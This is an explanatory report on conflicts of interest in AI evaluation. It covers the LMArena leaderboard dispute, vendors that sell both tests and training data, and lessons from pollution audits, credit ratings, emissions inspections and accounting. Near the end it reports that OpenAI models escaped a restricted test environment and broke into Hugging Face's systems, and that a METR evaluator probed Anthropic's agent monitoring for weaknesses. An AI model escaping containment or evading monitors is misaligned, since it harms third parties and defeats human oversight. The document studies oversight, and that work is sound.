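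Arena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as it had capacity to run. It said that large labs submitted more because they built more, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere submitted private versions only for their study, and that they learned of private testing by asking Arena's organizers about something else. Despite the public policy, other developers may not have known that they could test privately.

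The two sides disagreed most sharply about how much a developer could gain by picking the best of several versions. Singh and colleagues simulated this with versions whose average score was 1,200. They reported a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one part of the paper and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the gain depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

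These figures mostly measure different things. After 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. If 50 versions are equally good, the luckiest will score about 14 points too high on average, close to Arena's figure. A 50-point gain from choosing the best of 20 requires versions that really differ, with a standard deviation of about 27 points. A 100-point gain from choosing the best of ten requires a standard deviation of about 65. Most of the gain in these cases is real, in that Arena's voters do prefer the chosen version. Arena made this argument itself, saying that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

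That defense works only if the public gets the model the voters liked. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick appeared on the leaderboard in an experimental version customized to appeal to human voters. According to a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, Arena released more than 2,000 of the battles, added the public version to the ranking and said Meta should have made the customization clearer. The retailer can learn little from the customized version's score about the model it can actually use.

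Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model without telling Arena, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly pointed out that the copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise, but a developer that publishes only the higher score still benefits from that noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, and this 38-point gap was larger than luck alone would usually produce.

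Arena's better argument is that luck affects a model's score less as visitors vote on the released model. If a model starts with 3,000 votes and a score 11 points too high, 27,000 new votes reduce the excess to about 1 point. The retailer can wait for those votes, but developers routinely cite their rank at launch, when the score is least reliable.

Arena's first response stressed that it published only the released model's score. Willison was disappointed and thought this missed the point, because hiding the other scores rewards developers for gaming the system and conceals how good their typical attempts are.

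### Who gets the data

When a developer's model takes part in a battle, the developer receives the visitor's request and so learns what Arena's users ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, had received a combined 29.7%. On its busiest day, a model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for one from Reka, a smaller company.

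Arena accused the researchers of undercounting open models at 8.8% of the leaderboard, when its own figure was 40.9%. The 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models. In the published paper, these make up 8.9% and open-weight models 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena also said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because visitors then enjoy the site more. That is a good reason for a website to do so, but the practice also gives the leading developers more data.

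Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model to find out whether the data helps. The copies differed only in the share of their training examples that came from Arena (0%, 30% or 70%). On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users, the copies beat a competing model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The Arena data made the model much better at answering Arena-style requests without improving its answers to exam questions.

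Arena replied that an LLM judge had scored those answers, so the result didn't apply to its human voters. The researchers answered that rankings on ArenaHard closely match rankings on the real site, with a correlation of 98.6%. But Zhou's experiments with judges suggest that a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on this kind of data. The researchers' experiment is good evidence that Arena's data can raise a model's score without improving the model generally, but it doesn't show how many points a developer would gain on Arena itself.

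LMArena argues that developers can't prepare for its test because about 70% of each month's requests are new. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the requests they received in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January, or 9% counting near-copies. Too few requests repeat for memorized answers to help much, but a developer could still learn which subjects come up and what kinds of answers users prefer.

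Retiring models can also distort the ranking. Arena had officially retired 47 models, but Singh and colleagues counted 205 that had almost stopped appearing. They simulated votes on four models, with voters gradually moving from one kind of task to another. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. When they removed the losing model halfway through, before it could do better on the second kind, the order of all four changed. In the real data, 80% of proprietary models had been retired, officially or in effect, compared with 88% to 89% of open ones.

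### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a developer could test at once, perhaps to three. Arena did not agree to either, but it promised to state that every developer may test several versions and to mark retired models clearly. It also promised that, if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model received 2,000 new votes.

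Of the developers counted on the main ranking in early 2025, only Meta would have exceeded that threshold, since Google had exactly ten. The label would also be removed rather early. If Arena keeps the old votes in the calculation, 2,000 new votes would only reduce an 11-point excess from 3,000 old votes to about 7 points.

By 2026, Arena kept a public list of retired models and a dated log of changes to its scoring. It also still tested unreleased models under code names. Arena says this testing lets the public influence which models move forward, a choice developers would otherwise make privately. The testing is also close to what Arena now sells, since a developer with many candidate models has many reasons to pay for detailed feedback.

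The imbalances that Singh and colleagues found arose while Arena was an academic project with no paid evaluation service, so the paid service did not cause them. Singh and colleagues suggest that the imbalances grew gradually out of design choices and concessions to large developers. Arena needed those developers' newest models to attract visitors, and would have depended on them even if it had never charged anyone. The paid service adds a financial reason to keep the same developers happy.

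### Selling the test and the training data

Some companies that publish scores for AI models also sell developers the means to improve them. Scale AI supplies human-written training data to model developers and has published rankings of their models since 2024. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive. Three months later, Scale launched a new ranking based on votes by contributors in more than 100 countries, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). The ranking included models from Meta's competitors.

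Design Arena is a much smaller example, with about ten employees. According to Sacra's investment research profile, *Design Arena*, leading developers pay the company for private evaluations, data on people's preferences and launch-day benchmarking. Most of its revenue comes from a few of them, so losing one could badly hurt the company.

Selling both tests and training data can inflate a score even if the company never leaks a test question. For example, a company might hire accountants to write 1,000 bookkeeping tasks, publish a test based on 200 of them, and sell the other 800 to a developer for training. The developer's model scores 40% on the test before training and 60% after. On tasks written by other accountants, it improves only to 45%, because much of what it learned was how the first group words its questions and what kind of answers it prefers. The developer can still advertise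 the 20-point gain, and the testing company can cite it when advertising its data.

The retailer could guard against this by testing the model on its own tickets. It could also ask whether the people who wrote the test had written training data for any of the models on the list.

Critics of these rankings often have a financial interest too. Surge AI, which sells training data and competes with Arena for the same budgets, checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It argued that voters favor answers that look impressive over answers that are correct. Surge may well be right about the voters, but it chose which votes to highlight and who judged the answers.

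### Buying the tools

A developer can also buy the company that makes the testing tools, or hire its staff. In August 2025, Anthropic hired the founders and much of the staff of Humanloop, whose software helped companies test and manage their AI applications. Humanloop told its customers that it would close the product the following month. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it was buying Statsig, which makes software for A/B tests, for $1.1 billion in stock. OpenAI said that Statsig would keep operating independently and serving its existing customers. In March 2026, OpenAI announced a deal to buy Promptfoo, which makes a widely used tool for finding weaknesses in AI applications, and said it would continue to develop the open-source version.

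These purchases are less worrying than a ranking owned by a competitor, because a testing tool doesn't publish a verdict on anyone. The retailer supplies the cases and decides what counts as a good answer, and if the code is open, its engineers can check how the tool calculates a score. The risk is in the defaults that most users never change, such as the ready-made test questions or the model that judges the answers. If an OpenAI-owned tool used an OpenAI model as its default judge, the retailer should rerun any close comparison with a different judge before choosing between OpenAI and a competitor.

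Humanloop's customers had the more immediate problem of moving their tests elsewhere within weeks. A company that loses its old tests in such a move loses the baseline for judging its next model.

### Can reputation keep a tester honest?

A testing company can answer that its business depends on its reputation. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* argues that Arena is more exposed to a loss of trust than Surge or Mercor, which sell training data, because Arena's main asset is a public ranking that customers must trust. Suppose that favoring one developer would preserve $10 million in revenue, while being caught would cost $50 million. Favoring that developer would then be profitable on average only if the chance of being caught were below 20%.

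As with other repeat business, Arena has an incentive to make its private reports accurate, because the developers that pay for them also rely on them. The people who rely on its free ranking, however, aren't paying customers. Developers want the public to believe the ranking because they quote it, but each developer also wants to rank higher.

Arena's history gives the argument mixed support. It published enough data for its critics to check its work, which a company planning to cheat would be unlikely to do, and it changed some of its policies after they complained. But the public dispute about fairness didn't stop its business from growing, and its annualized revenue passed $100 million little more than a year after *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared. Customers may have thought the criticism exaggerated or the changes sufficient. Scale's deal with Meta hurt its business more clearly,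 since OpenAI and Google reportedly cut back their work with it. But their main concern was that Meta might learn about their research, not that Scale's rankings would become biased.

Epoch AI, a research group, published a set of very hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for the work, but Epoch disclosed this only on December 20, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. In January 2025, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them and that Epoch was preparing a held-out set. He said a contract had prevented earlier disclosure and admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to inform the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

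Three months later, Epoch tested OpenAI's publicly released version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%. It noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different set of problems, so the lower score didn't prove that the first was false. But Epoch still published a result that was unflattering to the company that had funded the test. The damage to Epoch's reputation in January may have made it more careful to show its independence, which would be consistent with the argument about reputation.

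The case of Evolv, which sells AI-based weapons scanners to schools and stadiums, makes it harder to rely on reputation. A center for sports security at the University of Southern Mississippi tested its scanner in 2021, and a favorable report was published. In 2022, the BBC described a fuller version that the center had not published, in which the scanner missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs. With so few trials, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 60%, but any rate in that range would matter to a school.

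Based on emails it had obtained, the security equipment trade publication IPVM alleged that Evolv had helped edit the public report. Evolv defended withholding details by saying they could help attackers. That is a serious reason to withhold some results, such as the angle at which a knife gets through, but a much weaker reason to publish the praise without saying that the scanner often misses large knives.

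The university center had a reputation to lose, but readers of the public report had no way of knowing that anything was missing. In November 2024, two years after the BBC reported the missed knives, the FTC accused Evolv of making false marketing claims about its scanners' ability to detect weapons. Under the settlement, Evolv had to stop making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts. Evolv admitted no wrongdoing and said that the FTC had not challenged the scanners' fundamental effectiveness.

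## What happened in industries where the client pays the certifier

Readers of the public report on Evolv's scanner had nothing to compare it with. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues solved this problem for pollution audits by having a second team repeat some of the auditors' measurements. They also changed how auditors were hired and paid at a randomly chosen half of the factories. Their experiment, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), is probably the best evidence on the client-pays model from any industry.

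### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chooses and pays its own audit firm. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and send their report to the factory and the state regulator.

The High Court, which created the system, built in several safeguards. An audit firm may work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can decertify a firm that files false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told the economists that the audits were unreliable. Factories also reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably skipping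 some measurements.

To check the reports, the economists sent staff from engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places, without warning. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Auditors working under the usual system reported that 7% of factories exceeded it, but the college staff found that 59% did. The auditors also reported that 73% of factories were just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the college staff found only 19% in that range.

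The back-checks did not show the same cluster of readings below the limit. They would have if the cluster had an innocent cause, such as factories cleaning up just enough to comply or the regulator setting the limit at a level most factories already met.

The back-checks also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. An auditor trying to please a client has no reason to make a clean factory look dirtier. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to write down a figure just under the limit than to take a proper sample, so auditors probably reported some of the false readings to save work. An evaluation vendor on a low flat fee is similarly tempted to test 50 conversations when the job needs 1,000.

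### What happened when factories no longer chose their auditors

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. For 233 of them, the economists assigned an auditor at random and paid it 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever it reported. The engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of these auditors' readings. The auditors knew about the back-checks but not when they would happen. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

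Under the usual system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of all pollution readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut this by about 80%, but some false reporting continued. Auditors still put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported far fewer readings as compliant at the factories that hadn't hired them. The improvement therefore didn't depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. This is a reason for a company hiring an AI evaluator to consider the contract terms as carefully as the evaluator's reputation.

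About six months after the last audits, the factories under the new arrangement were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest factories accounted for most of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. That fits the way the regulator punished violations, which gave the dirtiest factories the most to fear from accurate reports. The regulator issued a closure warning or had a factory's power cut off in fewer than 10% of cases when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit.

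The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction. A few factories in the comparison group had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. The economists had good reason to think the high readings were genuine, because those factories had long records of violations.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes largely as a package, because they had too few factories to test each one separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the factory. The back-checks or the fee, which was nearly twice the usual price, may have contributed more.

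Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, though something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at factories under the usual system.

The economists also argue that the parts depend on each other. If the factory still chose the auditor, a reputation for leniency would bring in work even with back-checks. Auditors assigned at random but paid too little would skip measurements, and auditors who were paid more but never checked could easily take the money without doing the work.

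### Back-checking an AI system

In Gujarat, both teams measured the same pollutants with the same methods, typically about ten days apart. Some measurements of AI systems are just as concrete. The furniture retailer can look up whether a refund went through or a ticket reached the right department. A second tester can also run a saved version of an agent on exactly the same cases, an advantage the back-checkers lacked because a chimney's emissions change from day to day.

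No instrument can measure whether a reply to an angry customer was helpful. Suppose a vendor counts 60% of 200 conversations as solved and the retailer's own reader counts 54%. The vendor may have been generous, or the two may have different standards. To find out, the retailer could first have two people with no stake in the result read the same 200 conversations. If their totals also differ by 6 points, the vendor's figure isn't suspicious.

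*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) proposes rules for independent bodies that would check AI systems. The rules would separate the criteria that evaluators can already measure well enough from those that still lack a reliable method, and evaluators would have to disclose when a question has no reliable method. For those questions, randomly assigning evaluators and paying them a fixed fee would still remove their reason to please the client. Paying for accuracy would be risky, though, because an evaluator could earn the bonus by guessing what the second evaluator would conclude.

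Factories also knew when the pollution auditors were coming and could run their filters that day. An AI company can likewise give evaluators a version made for the test, as Meta did when it entered a customized Llama 4 on Arena's leaderboard. Back-checks solve this problem only if they are unannounced.

### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Early on, agencies charged the investors who used the ratings, but by the 1970s they were charging the issuers, the companies that sell the bonds. One possible reason, mentioned in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011), is that cheap photocopying was spreading at the time, which made it easy for subscribers to pass on ratings they had paid for.

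Of the two main agencies, Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974, so for four years they rated many of the same bonds under different arrangements. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this gap to study the effect of the change. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bonds. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

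The average rise in S&P's ratings was small, about 20% of a rating category. According to Jiang and colleagues, this rise saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. But S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A general change in S&P's methods would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

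However, higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after the switch, agencies paid by issuers became better and faster at predicting defaults, compared with agencies paid by investors. It interprets the higher ratings that Jiang and colleagues found as a sign of better information. This is plausible because, as Becker and Milbourn note, agencies use an issuer's private information only when the issuer pays. S&P may have rated bonds too low before the switch because it knew too little about the issuers.

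Both explanations could be partly right. An agency could learn more from issuers that pay it and still be a little too generous to the most valuable ones. The same trade-off exists in AI, where a developer that pays for an evaluation may give the evaluator access to logs and unreleased models that outsiders never see. A rule against client payment would need to secure that access some other way.

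Going back to charging investors wouldn't remove the conflict either. An investor that already owns a company's bonds gains when their rating goes up. In the experiment in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants' ratings tended to favor their client's investment position, though less so when the company's other investors were sophisticated. A retailer that pays for an evaluation of the AI system it uses has less reason to want a biased result, unless the manager who chose the system also has to report on how well it works.

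### When reputation fails

Rating agencies have long answered that their business depends on their reputation, much as Arena's defenders do. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, worked out when that argument fails. In their model, an agency that privately believes a bond is bad gains by rating it as good if

*F* > *q* × *L*

Here *F* is the fee the agency gains now, *L* is the future business it loses if investors catch it, and *q* is the chance of being caught. Investors can catch the agency only if the bond defaults, so *q* is the chance that the agency was right to think the bond was bad, multiplied by the chance that a bad bond defaults.

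Suppose the agency earns a $500,000 fee if it inflates a bond's rating and loses $5 million in future business if it is caught. When it judges a bond to be bad, it is right 90% of the time, and 20% of bad bonds default. The chance of being caught is then 18% and the average loss from lying is $900,000, which is more than the fee, so the agency tells the truth. In a boom, perhaps only 5% of bad bonds default. The chance of being caught falls to 4.5% and the average loss to $225,000, so the same agency gains by inflating the rating.

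Booms also raise the fee an agency can earn by lying, because more investors take ratings at face value and issuers will pay more to reach them. Bolton and colleagues cite a study that found ratings of mortgage-backed securities were least accurate at the peak of the housing boom. They also quote an April 2007 email in which a rating agency analyst wrote that an investment "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

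An issuer that brings repeat business has more influence over a credit rating agency, because the agency could lose many fees by disappointing it. In a sample of subprime mortgage deals examined by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, 12 firms arranged 80% of the deals. Companies that test AI models for a handful of large developers are in a similar position to the agencies.

The chance of being caught is the hardest part of the inequality to transfer to AI. A default is public, and the model assumes that investors can then tell a lie from an honest mistake. When an AI agent does worse than its evaluation indicated, often only the buyer can notice, and the evaluator can say that the buyer's customers ask harder questions than those in the evaluation. If the risk is a rare disaster, a lenient evaluator might go years before one happens and exposes it. Reputation should therefore be most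 effective at keeping evaluators honest about ordinary failures that many buyers can count and compare.

### Shopping for a good rating

Ratings can also mislead when every agency is honest. In Bolton and colleagues' model, an issuer sees a proposed rating before deciding whether to pay to have it published. Choosing among agencies' ratings in this way is called *rating shopping*. If each agency wrongly approves a bad bond 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the issuer's chance of getting at least one good rating for that bond is 20% with one agency, 36% with two, and 67% with five. Investors who see only the good rating don't know how many others the issuer turned down.

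Trusting investors, unlike careful ones, would not be suspicious of a missing rating. Under the model's assumptions, two competing agencies can therefore leave the market worse off than a single agency would, even though two ratings contain more information than one.

Kalkar and colleagues warn that the same thing could happen with AI evaluations, because developers currently choose and pay for their own. A developer that commissions three evaluations and publishes the best one is acting like a bond issuer that gets several ratings and publishes the highest. This affects readers much as Meta's private testing on Arena did.

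In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three main credit rating agencies that issuers would pay upfront, whatever the rating. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the reason to inflate ratings, but issuers can still hide the ones they don't like. Bolton and colleagues therefore also recommend compulsory disclosure of every rating an agency produces. They add that an agency paid in advance has less reason to do careful work, so someone may need to oversee its methods. An AI buyer could similarly ask the developer to pay for the test in advance, list every evaluation it commissioned, and provide a description of the method detailed enough for someone else to repeat it.

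### Whether competition helps

Normally, a company that sells bad measurements should lose customers to one that sells good ones. Becker and Milbourn tested this using the growth of Fitch, which had long been much smaller than Moody's and S&P. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 but about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, so they could compare those industries.

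As Fitch gained market share in an industry, the two older agencies' ratings rose, became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded, and predicted defaults less well. In one analysis, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safer when Fitch's share was small, but only 2.2 times as likely when its share was large.

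Shopping for ratings can't easily explain this, because Moody's and S&P rate almost every public US corporate bond whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn think competition made a good reputation less valuable by reducing the agencies' expected future profits. In the example above, a rival that halves the agency's future business to $2.5 million lowers the average cost of lying from $900,000 to $450,000. That is less than the fee, so inflating the rating becomes profitable even without a boom.

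The finding is disputed because Fitch may have grown most in industries where ratings were going to be high anyway. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, reexamined the corporate bond market and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after accounting for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had tried to rule out this explanation, partly by predicting Fitch's growth from its market shares in 1995.

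The evidence on government ratings is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. It also found that pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

Becker and Milbourn themselves point to markets where competition seems to improve quality. One is stock analysis, where investors who use the recommendations pay for them indirectly and the forecasts soon prove right or wrong. Bond ratings can take much longer to test, because a bond may not mature for 10 or 20 years after its first rating. An evaluator that a retailer hires to test a support agent is closer to the stock analyst, provided the retailer tracks the agent's results itself, while one hired by a developer to vouch for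 a new model's safety is closer to the rating agency.

### Car inspections in New York

The best large-scale evidence that competition can corrupt an inspection comes from car emissions tests. New York State licenses private garages to run them, and drivers choose which garage to use. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. About 7% of cars failed, so with one more competitor nearby, roughly one in every 100 cars that would have failed passed instead.

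The state fixes the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't charge less to attract drivers, but they can pass more cars. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same facility the next year, and a returning driver is worth far more than the test fee. The researchers cite an estimate of over $2,200 a year for servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, about half of which would be the garage's gross margin. A garage can also earn money by failing a car and repairing it, but the driver can take the car elsewhere.

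Garages were not assigned to neighborhoods at random, so cars in places with many garages could have been cleaner. Bennett and colleagues adjusted for each car's make, model, age, mileage and area, and the effect remained. They also looked at facilities that test only their own organization's vehicles, such as those run by police departments and universities. These facilities have no customers to lose, and their pass rates didn't rise when there were more garages nearby.

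The effect was also stronger for cars that were easier to pass dishonestly. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before the test, but the car's computer then shows that some of its self-checks are incomplete. The rules allowed two incomplete checks for cars built up to 2000 and only one for newer cars. In laboratory tests, half of the failing cars could pass after a reset with two incomplete checks allowed, and about a quarter could with one. This small change in the rules made cheating harder without changing anyone's fee, an approach also supported by the earlier model of a vendor inflating its results.

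New garages were more lenient than established ones when they faced competition, presumably because they had few regular customers and couldn't attract more by lowering prices. A buyer might expect similar leniency from new AI evaluators, although they can offer discounts instead.

One more competitor adds little leniency compared with the total cheating that other researchers have estimated. Bennett and colleagues cite studies of older tailpipe tests in California, Mexico and New York, in which an estimated 20% to 50% of cars that should have failed passed fraudulently. Much of the problem may therefore exist wherever drivers can choose their inspector, regardless of how many inspectors there are.

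Drivers want their cars to pass emissions tests, while other people breathe most of the fumes. An AI developer that needs a certificate to show customers is in a similar position to these drivers, so competition among evaluators for developers' business could do similar harm.

### Bias without intent

The garages and the Gujarat auditors mostly seem to have known what they were doing. Duflo and colleagues also cite work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others, who argued that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman developed this idea in a 2006 article on accountants' independence. They described a process they called "moral seduction", in which an auditor accepts one debatable judgment in the client's favor, then another, and gradually comes to share the client's view without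 deciding to mislead anyone.

If they are right, stricter punishment for fraud won't help much, because people don't expect punishment for a judgment they believe is correct. Disclosing the conflict won't correct the judgment either. Removing the auditor's stake in the client should work better.

The Gujarat experiment is consistent with that advice, since the same audit firms reported differently when they no longer depended on the factory. But it is weak evidence about unconscious bias, because an auditor who writes down a reading without taking a sample knows the reading is made up. Unconscious bias should matter more when the assessor has discretion. There is much more room for sincere disagreement about how to score "ok, I'll try that" at the end of a support conversation than about a pollution reading. An AI evaluator could therefore be more honest than a pollution auditor and still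 be more biased.

Suppose it is unclear whether 300 of 1,000 conversations were solved. A neutral reader would count 50% of them as solved and a friendly reader 60%, which would raise the total by 30 conversations, or 3 percentage points. Hiding whether each conversation came from the client's new system or the old one would stop the reader from favoring either, even unintentionally.

### The compromise in accounting

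Accountants have long had to deal with both deliberate and unconscious bias, and they treat the form of the fee separately from who pays it. The company being audited still pays the auditor, but under SEC Rule 2-01(c)(5), an accountant who provides any service to an audit client for a contingent fee is not independent. The professional code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants also bars members from working for a contingent fee for clients whose accounts they audit.

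The ban on contingent fees removes an auditor's most direct incentive to approve doubtful profits. If an auditor earned 1% of the profit it approved, approving a doubtful $1 million would earn it $10,000. Under a flat fee, it would earn nothing extra, though it might still worry about losing the client. Bond ratings lacked even this protection when issuers paid only for ratings they chose to publish.

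There are practical reasons to let the client pay. The company has the records and benefits when investors trust its accounts. Learning a large company's books is also expensive, so Duflo and colleagues suggest that an outside authority assigning financial auditors might need to appoint them for several years at a time.

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress let companies continue to pay their own auditors but added protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies and barred auditors from selling their clients certain other services that could be more lucrative than the audit. Three former SEC chairmen wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

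Nobody has tested this compromise as rigorously as Duflo and colleagues tested the audits in Gujarat. When they published their results in 2013, they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. Their comparison group still offers evidence, because it used Gujarat's usual system, which failed badly despite having certified auditors, limits on how long they could serve one client and a penalty for false reports. American accounting differs in having a few large firms with valuable reputations and a board that inspects samples of their work. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputational incentives are stronger in such markets but doubt that they are enough without a regulator.

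AI certifiers could easily copy some of these rules, such as refusing contingent fees. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators not to sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. They also want developers to pay into a common fund that chooses the evaluator, which goes further than the accounting rules.

But a flat fee protects less in AI than in accounting. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against detailed standards that neither of them wrote. Kalkar and colleagues note that AI still lacks established standards for judging evaluators' competence and the validity of their methods. An AI evaluator often helps choose the test, the cases and the passing score, so it can favor a client before measuring anything. In the retailer's case, an evaluator could test the agent mainly on questions about opening hours, charge a flat fee, report every answer accurately and still give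 the retailer a misleading result.

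## Independent audits of AI companies and who funds them

The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, known as *frontier* developers, do most of their own testing. They usually release a new model with a *system card*, a report on the model's abilities and risks and the tests used to assess them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, traced every evaluation cited in 75 of these cards to the organization that ran it and then to that organization's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, and outsiders ran the other 166 or so, about two per card.

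The same outside organizations helped evaluate multiple developers, and in some cases a developer had funded an organization that helped evaluate it. Funding came from a small group of charities, companies and governments, and was more concentrated than expected by chance. If one foundation supports three evaluators that all reach the same conclusion, their agreement deserves somewhat less weight than agreement among evaluators with no shared funder.

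The count gives a quick benchmark and a month-long investigation equal weight. It also depends on what evaluators and funders disclose and on the card, which the developer writes. If a developer commissions three outside tests and cites only two, the count misses the third. The mapping shows who paid whom, but not whether the payments changed any results.

### Evaluators inside the company

Most outside evaluators have tested models remotely, by sending them requests. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue that remote testing misses the risks that arise when developers use their own AI agents internally, with access to company systems. They recommend *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside the company and can see roughly what a senior safety employee can.

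METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI, tried this first. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

The second attempt followed an accident. During internal testing, OpenAI's models escaped from a restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

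Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. Neither promise settled who would choose or pay the evaluators.

### The evaluators' own rules

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organizations, wrote AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. In a critical blog post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes the standard's main rules on money. The developer must not have organizational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including shares in the developer or a competitor, and must state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for either. Evaluators record their answers in a checklist.

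SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster, helped write the standard and has published an account of how it applies the standard. It asks some companies to cover its costs, accepts no money for other assessments, and discloses which assessments were funded this way. It never accepts funding that depends on the results. Developers can read a report before publication and ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they cannot remove an unfavorable finding.

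SecureBio also keeps a private set of tasks and checks whether models do worse on these than on the tasks it has shared. It gives developers only summary scores, so that they can't tell which tasks to work on. Both measures guard against developers tuning their models to the test, which a rule about fees would not prevent.

In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with stricter conditions. It states that frontier companies should not own or govern the organizations that evaluate them. It also states that evaluators should not accept payment that depends on their findings, a rule that also applies to accountants, or have "other significant commercial business" with the company.

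The condition about other business addresses a conflict of interest that a flat fee doesn't remove. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $2 million for an assessment, regardless of the findings, and $20 million for consulting. The developer can still cancel the consulting if it dislikes the findings.

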